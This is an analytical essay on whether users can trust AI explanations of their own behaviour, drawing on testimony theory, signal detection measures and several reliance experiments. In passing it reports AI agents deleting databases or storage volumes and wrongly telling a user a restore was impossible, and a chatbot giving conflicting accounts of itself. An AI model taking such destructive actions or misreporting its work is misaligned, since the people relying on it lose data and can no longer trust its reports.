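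Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has for judging an expert. An ordinary person can't tell in advance whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. Many of a model's answers can eventually be checked in this way, but most of its explanations of itself can't, because no later event reveals why it gave an answer.

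The exception is an explanation that predicts what the model will do in other cases. The chest-pain explanation did this for the 42-year-old, but its prediction was wrong. A hospital that ran thousands of cases could record how often such predictions were right. A patient with a single diagnosis could not, but might be able to rely on the hospital's record.

### Whether a model can testify

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's output counts as testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that it does not. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. They conclude that because machines cannot bear responsibility, their outputs give no reason for belief unless a person vouches for them.

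AI has been compared to Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a measuring instrument's reading, but the parrot has claimed nothing. The person who vouches for a machine doesn't always need to understand how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has observed it to be reliable.

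That condition is much easier to meet for answers than for self-explanations. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes a similar case for AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, arguing that scientists can rely on an opaque system without the kind of trust they place in colleagues. It replies to Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), which argues that opaque AI creates a problem for the widely accepted view that collaborative science needs trust between people who can be held accountable. Biologists can compare AlphaFold2's predictions with protein structures measured in a laboratory. To vouch for a model's explanations, someone would have to compare them with the real causes of its answers, which the user in the argument cannot do.

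On the other side, Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the usual theories of testimony were designed around people. They exclude chatbots because chatbots have no intentions, cannot bear responsibility and cannot be trusted in the full sense. Yet people do form beliefs from what chatbots tell them. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that states something, that a machine generates and delivers with no other person directly involved, and that seems to its audience like a human's words. The output doesn't have to be reliable. A false explanation of a deletion can meet all three conditions, so a user can't decide whether to believe an explanation from the label alone.

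Petruzella objects that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and cite them, but dismiss whatever they write about their inner states. He wants these claims to be evaluated fairly, not necessarily believed. This is reasonable, but a fair evaluation can still treat a model's claims about history differently from its claims about itself. Historians wrote and corrected many of the texts from which a model learned the date of the Battle of Hastings, but nobody wrote or corrected a text about why the model deleted a particular storage volume this morning. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues more generally that text derived from human testimony inherits that testimony's support only if the effects of such correction survive training.

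According to Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, a self-report is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the system that produced it and is connected to the state it describes. Šekrst tested models' descriptions of themselves, including claims about consciousness, and found none that met both conditions. One model, asked to write its own diary, described a typical human day. These were small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the results don't settle what current chatbots can do. But the same conditions apply when an agent writes "I panicked". The sentence is evidence of panic only if something in the agent that could reasonably be called panic helped to cause it. A model could also write it because people often write such things after accidents.

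### Restore or rebuild

A user who cannot check a model's explanation may still be able to check a claim that matters more. Suppose an agent deletes a database and tells the engineer that it cannot be restored, as Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin. She can spend half an hour trying the restore before she commits to 40 hours of rebuilding the database by hand.

Let *p* be the probability that the restore works, *c* the cost of trying it and *R* the cost of rebuilding. If she accepts the agent's claim, her cost is *R*. If she tries the restore first, her expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*R*, because she rebuilds only if it fails. Trying it first has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *R*. Here that is 0.5 ÷ 40, or 1.25%, so she should accept the claim without trying the restore only if she is at least 98.75% sure that it is true.

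The agent's word is unlikely to make her that sure. Suppose that before she read the agent's claim, she thought the restore had an 80% chance of working, which puts the odds that it is impossible at 1 to 4. Suppose also that agents like this one write "impossible" in 95% of the cases where a restore is impossible and in 20% of the cases where it would work. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75, so the new odds are 4.75 to 4, and the probability that the restore is impossible is about 54%. She should still try the restore, because doing so reduces the time she can expect to spend from 40 hours to about 22. Skipping the trial would be reasonable only if the agent's claim had a likelihood ratio of at least 316, because she starts from odds of 1 to 4 and needs 79 to 1.

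A trial can also do damage. If the attempt had a 20% chance of destroying other data that would take 100 hours to replace, it would add 20 hours to the expected cost, and she would do better to rebuild. But if she could remove that risk by spending two and a half hours copying the disk first, the trial would cost three hours in all and still be worthwhile. With a 46% chance that the restore works, the cost of a safe trial changes the result as follows:

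| Cost of trying the restore | Expected total if she tries it first | Total if she rebuilds at once | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 22.2 hours | 40 hours | 1.25% |
| 3 hours | 24.7 hours | 40 hours | 7.5% |
| 20 hours | 41.7 hours | 40 hours | 50% |

The last row is the only case in which she should act on the agent's claim without trying the restore. Even then, she can first spend ten minutes reading the hosting company's documentation or asking its support staff. If she learns that restores of this kind usually work, the 20-hour attempt becomes worthwhile again.

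## Calibrated trust, and how to measure what an explanation does to it

In the example, the engineer deciding whether to try the restore knew the rates at which agents write "impossible" rightly and wrongly. Someone reading a model's explanation of itself usually doesn't know such rates and judges the explanation by how convincing it seems. Researchers can measure whether the explanation makes people's trust better or worse. They have to test separately whether people know how often a system is right and whether they know when it is right, because an explanation may improve one and damage the other.

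### How often, and when

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call trust that exceeds a system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Either can cause problems. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

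Lee and See also use the term resolution for how closely trust follows differences in what a system can do. Someone with poor resolution trusts a chatbot about equally on school algebra and obscure court cases. Discrimination is the same idea applied to single answers.

A user can have calibrated trust without any discrimination. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user knows this rate but can't judge any of the answers, so she accepts 70 of them at random. On average she accepts 49 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy exactly, yet only 70% of the answers she accepts are right, the same share as in the whole batch. The table compares her with three other users:

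| User | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a random 70 | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Knows the subject, distrusts the system | 45 | 1 | 74 |
| Knows the subject, trusts the system about right | 65 | 5 | 90 |

The random user would have done better to accept everything, because 21 of the 30 answers she rejects are right. The distrustful expert accepts fewer than half of the answers from a system that is right 70% of the time, so his trust is badly calibrated, but 45 of the 46 answers he accepts are right. Telling him the system's accuracy would help him, but it wouldn't help the random user, who already knows it. She needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which an explanation might provide.

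### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole. He has over-relied on the model even if he doubted it. The random user above over-relies 21 times and under-relies 21 times.

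Researchers often use an easier measure, the rate at which people agree with the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported it. This rate rises whether people accept more right answers or more wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis also describe a stricter method, which asks people for their own answer first and then counts only the cases where the AI disagreed, because someone who accepts an answer she had already reached hasn't relied on the AI for it. But a user who can't solve the problem has no first answer to give, so an experimenter has to measure how often she accepts right answers and how often she accepts wrong ones.

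One objection to this definition of over-reliance is that it depends on hindsight. A user who accepts a wrong answer has over-relied by definition, even if she had no way to know it was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It defines over-reliance as siding with the AI in disagreements more often than the ideal decision-maker would. It can then separate the avoidable losses that come from siding with the AI too often or too rarely from those that come from siding with it in the wrong cases.

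Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people sided with the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging when to side with it, so advising them to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem.

### Telling better, or accepting more

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a standard account. To apply the theory to an AI's answers, we assume that each answer gives the reader some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The reader accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

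An explanation can change a reader's verdicts in two ways. It can make wrong answers look worse relative to right ones, which separates the two groups of impressions. Or it can make every answer look somewhat better, which has the same effect as lowering the criterion. The reader accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, but is no better at telling them apart. Stanislaw and Todorov give a courtroom example in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

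The calculation needs two numbers. Let *H* be the share of right answers that people accept, and *F* the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is discrimination. It is 0 for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and it grows as they get better at it. The second, c, is the position of the criterion. It is 0 for someone who leans neither way and negative for someone who leans toward accepting.

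A reader who accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. If fluent explanations lower her criterion by half a standard deviation and do nothing else, she will accept about 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones. It would be true but misleading to advertise that the explanations help users recognize more of the right answers, because her d′ is still 1 and she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

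Overall accuracy doesn't separate the two effects either. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme ran through a set of words. AI recommendations lowered people's criterion, and lowered it most when they came with an explanation. But d′ and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change in criterion.

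A low criterion isn't always a mistake, because the best criterion depends on how often the system is right and on what errors cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for people who check AI-assisted work for errors. Rearranged for accepting answers, with each cost measured against making the correct choice, it tells a reader to accept when the likelihood ratio in favor of the answer exceeds:

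[P(wrong) ÷ P(right)] × [cost of accepting a wrong answer ÷ cost of rejecting a right one]

If a system is right 90% of the time and both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 1/9, so the reader should accept the answer unless the evidence against it is at least nine to one. If the answer is a drug dose, and accepting a wrong one does 90 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to 10 and the reader should reject nearly everything she can't confirm. On this account, over-reliance means setting the threshold too low for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means setting it too high.

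### An experiment in which readers could not check

In May 2026 a research team published an experiment on how explanations affect people who can't verify an answer. The team took physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the JEE, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and recruited participants online who mostly could not solve them. A typical problem was to evaluate an integral that requires a symmetry trick. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

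About 25 people took part in each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The fourth saw a post-hoc explanation, which a model wrote after being given the problem and the answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which a model gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

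The first two columns of figures below are the team's, as is the last. The others follow from the first two.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
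| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

The ratio is a likelihood ratio, with the reader's verdict as the evidence. If the odds that an answer is correct start out even, they rise to 1.28 to 1, or a probability of about 56%, when someone who has read a post-hoc explanation judges it correct. All five ratios are low. Even in the best group, a reader's approval would raise the probability only from 50% to 59%.

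The team defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It can move in the opposite direction from the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Readers of post-hoc explanations accepted more of the wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (58.0% against 54.2%), but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more of the right ones. False trust also depends on the system's error rate. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 8% with a post-hoc explanation.

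Every group leaned toward accepting answers. The best criterion was neutral (c = 0), since half the answers were wrong and both kinds of error cost 25 cents. People who read post-hoc explanations accepted 66% of answers, while people who saw only the answer accepted 57%. The explanation readers' acceptance rate was therefore further from the system's 50% accuracy, even though their d′ was higher.

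People don't lean this way in every setting. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets and looked at cases where the AI contradicted a judgment the person had already made. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43, close to that of the JEE readers who saw post-hoc explanations, but a c of about +0.63. Having an answer of their own, which most JEE participants did not, seems to make people reluctant to accept someone else's.

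### Persuasive, informative or both

JEE concludes that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. We can test this with signal detection theory. If post-hoc explanations had only persuaded, d′ would have stayed at the answer-only group's 0.16. Acceptance of right answers rose to 74%, so acceptance of wrong ones would have risen to about 69%, but it was 58%. For reasoning traces, the same calculation gives about 70%, but people accepted 54% of wrong answers, no more than with the answer alone.

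Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the explanations were both persuasive and somewhat informative. The team's measure of false trust supports this, since it was highest among people who saw no explanation. The figures also show that summaries led people to accept slightly more right answers and reject slightly more wrong ones than the answer alone did, which contradicts the team's statement that only two-sided explanations did both.

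An explanation could be informative by accident. A model arguing for a wrong value of an integral must make a mistake somewhere, and a reader who couldn't have solved the problem may still notice that a step doesn't follow. A trace may also show hesitation. Readers would get such clues less often if the model argued for wrong answers as smoothly as for right ones.

But the experiment was too small to establish any of this. Each condition had only 96 or 100 judgments on wrong answers, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. On wrong answers, the gap between post-hoc explanations and no explanation was about four judgments. Two-sided explanations and the answer alone each led to 110 acceptances out of 192, and the only difference was that seven more of the accepted answers were right with two-sided explanations.

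The same holds for d′. If we treat the judgments as independent, the difference in d′ between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.26. The largest gap in the table is about 0.4, and gaps that size occur fairly often by chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant made eight judgments and someone gullible about one answer is likely to be gullible about the next. The clearest difference is that people who saw traces or post-hoc explanations accepted about 14 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, which is about twice the standard error. On its own, this difference would fit equally well whether the added text persuaded people or informed them.

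The appendices contain significance tests, but these don't settle the matter either. The main analysis, a regression that allows for differences between participants and between problems, compares every condition with the two-sided explanations. It does not directly compare one-sided explanations with no explanation, which is the comparison that "persuasive but not informative" depends on. Of its 12 comparisons on accuracy and acceptance, two reach the usual 5% level:

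- People who saw only the answer had lower odds of a correct verdict than readers of two-sided explanations (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032).
- Readers of post-hoc explanations had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer than readers of two-sided ones (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017).

If no condition differed from any other, twelve tests at the 5% level would still produce about 0.6 false alarms on average. A simple correction for the number of tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, and neither result is close to that. The appendices also report simpler comparisons of the same percentages, without the regression, in which the 11-point gap in the acceptance of wrong answers between post-hoc and two-sided explanations is compatible with no difference. The regression shows practically no difference in accuracy between traces and two-sided explanations (p = 0.933).

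Two-sided explanations remain promising. Participants accepted wrong answers least often with them, plausibly because asking the model to argue against its answer gives it a chance to reveal a flaw that a one-sided explanation would omit. A larger experiment could confirm this and make better use of the confidence ratings, from 1 to 7, that JEE participants gave with every verdict. The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that graded ratings can test this assumption but yes-or-no verdicts can't.

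The best evidence for the team's pessimism about post-hoc explanations comes from the participants who most resemble a user with no means of checking. Before seeing the AI's answer, people stated whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Among those who said they could not solve it, readers of post-hoc explanations gave correct verdicts 51.2% of the time, little better than chance, and 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Readers of traces gave correct verdicts 58.9% of the time, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. For readers of two-sided explanations, the figures were 56.7% and 45.9%. People who saw only the answer gave correct verdicts 46.7% of the time. These subgroups are even smaller than the full samples, so the ranking could easily change if the study were repeated. But it fits the suggestion that readers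 get information from a one-sided argument only if they know enough to spot the bad step.

### The explanations people found most helpful

After each verdict, the team asked participants who had seen an explanation whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Their answers gave the experiment's firmest result. They said yes for 83.0% of post-hoc explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of reasoning traces. In the regression, the odds of a yes were 2.8 times as high for post-hoc explanations as for two-sided ones (95% interval 1.8 to 4.4).

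Given the question, the order should have been the reverse, because only the trace and its summary came from the attempt to solve the problem. The request for a post-hoc explanation included nothing from that attempt except the answer, so any match between the explanation and the route the model had taken was a coincidence. Length can't fully explain why people preferred the post-hoc explanation, because the summaries had the same 250-word limit. People seem to have judged whether they could now see why the answer might be right. This is the confusion between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, and the study measured it in ordinary readers.

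Among people who saw traces, feeling that they had understood went with much greater trust. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and 35.6% of the others. The published rates imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the helpful cases and 44% of the others, so a helpful rating had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favor of the answer being right. Acceptance therefore differed by 51 percentage points between the two groups, while the AI's accuracy differed by only about 11. Because the team asked for the verdict first, some participants may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

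## When explanations help people catch errors and when they only raise confidence

Most participants in the JEE experiment could not solve the problems themselves, and the explanations did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who can use an explanation to check the answer might gain more. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation.

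### An explanation as a cheaper check

Fok and Weld illustrate the claim with a maze. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person who gets only this report must either trust it or search the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. A line that crosses no walls proves that a route exists, but a line that crosses one doesn't rule out other routes, and an AI that reports "no route" has nothing to draw.

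Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed don't help people check the model's answer the way the drawn route does. When a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a typical explanation lists the facts that weighed most, such as earlier arrests. The list may describe the model accurately without helping a judge tell whether this defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to how well people decide individual cases, though they acknowledge that faithful explanations may help someone debug a model or predict how it will handle new cases.

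Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. People using the AI and its explanations outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also outperformed both when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation. The pattern is consistent, but Fok and Weld were sorting studies whose results were already public, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they classed written explanations of law-school logic questions as unverifiable, although a reader can compare such an explanation with the question line by line.

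*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats the decision to check an AI's answer as a question of effort. A person can accept the answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, an uncaught error wastes an hour, and doing the task alone takes 20 minutes. Accepting every answer wastes an average of 12 minutes per task. If a check takes 15 minutes and catches every error, checking takes an average of 19 minutes, because the person must also redo the fifth of the tasks that the AI got wrong. A hurried person would accept the answer. If the check takes three minutes, the average falls to seven and checking becomes the better choice. On this view, people often over-rely on AI because checking takes too much effort, and a designer can reduce that effort.

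In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this over-reliance. It fell further when the explanations were easier to follow, and it also fell when correct answers paid more.

For mazes, these results support the view that explanations help people catch errors when they reduce the work of checking. A maze explanation that is easy to follow is also easy to check, but this is not always true of explanations in prose. A smooth paragraph about why an agent deleted a storage volume takes 20 seconds to read, but the claim is still as hard to check as it was before. Citing a particular line in a log does reduce that work, at least for someone who can open the log.

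### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two very different kinds of problem. One was a visual puzzle in which the solver must work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel.

In the first experiment, 27 students worked on up to 16 puzzles. They answered each one on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text or a heatmap showing which parts of the image had most influenced the AI.

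| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose significantly (p = .010), but their accuracy did not improve. Some of that rise may have come from looking at the puzzle again, because every participant was on their third look by then. A comparison group that got a third look without an explanation would have shown how much.

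The second experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20. Each student attempted ten puzzles, and in the four groups with AI help, the AI was right on six of them. Students without AI got 24.6% right, while the groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four groups.

The groups seemed to differ more in how well they caught errors. Cohen and colleagues counted an error as recovered when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. Students who read text explanations recovered 16.2% of the errors (13 of 80), while students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option recovered 37.5% (30 of 80). Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers. The reported p-value of .055 comes from a test of all four AI groups together, so it doesn't measure how likely a gap this large between these two groups would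 be by chance.

The comparison is also weakened because the two groups had different models' mistakes to catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied both the answers and the explanations in the text group, but the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The measure was also strict, since a student who rightly suspected an answer but then picked another wrong panel counted as having missed the error.

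The students could have made better use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if each student had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice had a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept their own answer.

The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. It again had 20 students per group and ten questions, of which ChatGPT-5 got six right.

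| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations did best on every measure, and only the students who read them scored higher than the AI's own 60%. These students corrected more of the AI's errors than students who saw only its answer, whereas explanations that merely persuaded them would have led them to correct fewer. But of their 24-point gain over students who saw only the answer, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The evidence on corrections is less secure than the evidence on accuracy, because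 the paper prints the same test statistic for both, which suggests a misprint.

Explanations may have helped with one task and not the other because they were harder to check in one of them. An LSAT question gives the solver everything needed in words, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate sentences about rows and shapes back into a picture. If this is right, Fok and Weld were wrong to class LSAT explanations as unverifiable, but their main claim still holds. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason but warn that the tasks also differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations. The probabilities the models gave for their answers differed between the tasks too. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so a student who relied on that number would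 have missed the error.

### A larger study that found no benefit

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a larger experiment with LSAT-style questions and got a different result. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They analyzed data from 559 US adults, who each answered ten questions with help from an AI that got five right. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw summaries of its reasoning, and a third saw full reasoning traces.

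| | Answer only (187 people) | Summary (189) | Full trace (183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Both kinds of reasoning text raised trust, but neither raised scores. Everyone greatly overestimated how well they had done. People also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and on average they were only five to seven points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. That gap was about the same in all three groups.

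The low scores with full traces are hard to interpret. GPT-5's raw traces are hidden, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They also hid its answer behind a button until people had seen the trace, hoping to make them think for themselves. The low scores could come from the length of the traces, the style of the model, or the button. The comparison between summaries and bare answers has none of these problems, since GPT-5 produced both.

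That comparison is where the two studies conflict. Explanations added 24 points in the smaller one and summaries added nothing in the larger one, although both used versions of GPT-5. With only 20 people per group, Cohen and colleagues could easily have overestimated the effect, but a gap of 24 points is too big to dismiss as chance. Several differences in design could have contributed:

- **Room to improve.** With bare answers, people got 61.8% right in the larger study and 48.5% in the smaller one, even though the AI was less accurate in the larger one. Its participants worked in a chat window and could send the AI as many messages as they liked, which may have made their "answer only" condition more helpful.
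- **Payment.** Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each correct answer. Fernandes and colleagues offered a bonus of 40 pence for estimating one's own score correctly, which gave people no financial reason to raise it. In the maze studies, people over-relied less when correct answers paid more.
- **Readers.** The students had backgrounds in science and engineering, while the adults were a broader group with an average age of 41.
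- **Text.** The students read an explanation of the answer. The adults read a summary of a reasoning trace, which may have left out the step that would have exposed a mistake.

The choice of questions may matter as much as any of these. Participants in the smaller study all saw the same four wrong answers from the AI, and those in the larger study saw five. If the explanations for two of those answers happened to contain obvious flaws, that alone could produce a large benefit. Recruiting more readers makes the result more precise for those questions, but a study needs many wrong answers to show how often a model's explanations expose its errors in general.

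For now, the larger study is better evidence about the summaries that chat products show, because it tested that format directly. The smaller study shows that explanations can help when readers have the material to check them and a reason to do so.

How people used the text may also matter. In written comments, 28.6% of the summary group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the model's, while 27.5% described mostly taking the model's answer. In the full-trace group, 20.8% described comparing answers and 35.3% mostly taking the model's. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that chat products ask users for their own reasoning before showing the model's. The recommendation is plausible, but hiding the answer in the full-trace group had a similar purpose, and that group scored lowest.

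### Spotting a flaw and following a cue

People can find errors in reasoning when they are looking for them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in some reasoning traces and asked 50 people to identify any faulty step. People located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step traces. They located 57.1% when the model had first written a plan and then carried it out. Their false alarm rate on sound traces was also higher in the planned format, at 19.2% against 7.7%. Yet 13 people preferred the planned format overall and 11 preferred the plain one.

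These rates are based on few judgments. The false-alarm rates, for instance, would fit 5 of 26 and 2 of 26, a difference of three. People doing the task were also warned that a step might be wrong, while someone reading a chatbot's explanation gets no such warning.

Readers can spot some flaws without being warned about them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers. Contradictions are among the easiest flaws to catch because a reader can notice them without knowing anything about the subject, as with Grok's conflicting stories about its suspension.

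The same study found that clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. This fits the verifiability claim, since a source lets the reader check a fact without searching for it. But a better link to the evidence doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched a model's claims with evidence from research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly. One possible reason is that learning the new interface took effort they needed for their writing task.

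A model's stated confidence could spare readers from checking every answer if it showed which ones needed checking. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) used expected calibration error to compare the confidence of models with the confidence of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. This measure is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers across groups of answers sorted by confidence, with larger groups given more weight. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', mostly because people were too confident. The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not convey it.

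A statement of confidence in an explanation helps only if it is accurate, because people respond to it either way. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a model's answers to factual questions, with reasoning that was sometimes flawed. Some explanations ended with a statement that the model was confident in its reasoning, some with a statement that it was unsure, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of answers after the confident statement, 91% with neither statement and 84% after the unsure one. The quality of the reasoning made a smaller difference, with people accepting 94% of answers when it was sound and 86% when it was flawed.

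That last difference does not show success at catching wrong answers. In the published example, the model is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and it correctly answers no in both versions, but the flawed reasoning places Miami in California. A reader who rejected the answer because of that error would have noticed a real flaw in the reasoning but reached the wrong conclusion about Miami.

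Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied confidence labels and source icons with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one chatbot exchange about gardening, physics or medicine, with either a right or a wrong answer. One wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood-pressure drug. The researchers assigned the labels independently of whether the answer was right, so a "high confidence" label was equally likely to appear on a right answer or a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1).

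The labels still influenced people, even though they were uninformative. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence label and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. That difference is small, but it is about as large as the difference between their ratings of right answers (3.78) and wrong answers (3.63) across the whole experiment.

When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. One would expect this of sensible readers, since a label adds nothing once they know the truth. But the finding doesn't help someone who will never learn whether the answer is right. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while one took high confidence to mean that the AI had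 already double-checked.

The physics question is a useful test of how easy a check has to be for people to catch an error. The chatbot had to find the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block under a force of 4 newtons. In the wrong version, it showed its working but multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and got 8 instead of 2. Anyone who remembers the formula could catch this in seconds. But participants who saw a confidence indicator were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in physics than in gardening or medicine. The check may be impossible for readers who don't know the formula, and participants were not paid extra for getting it right.

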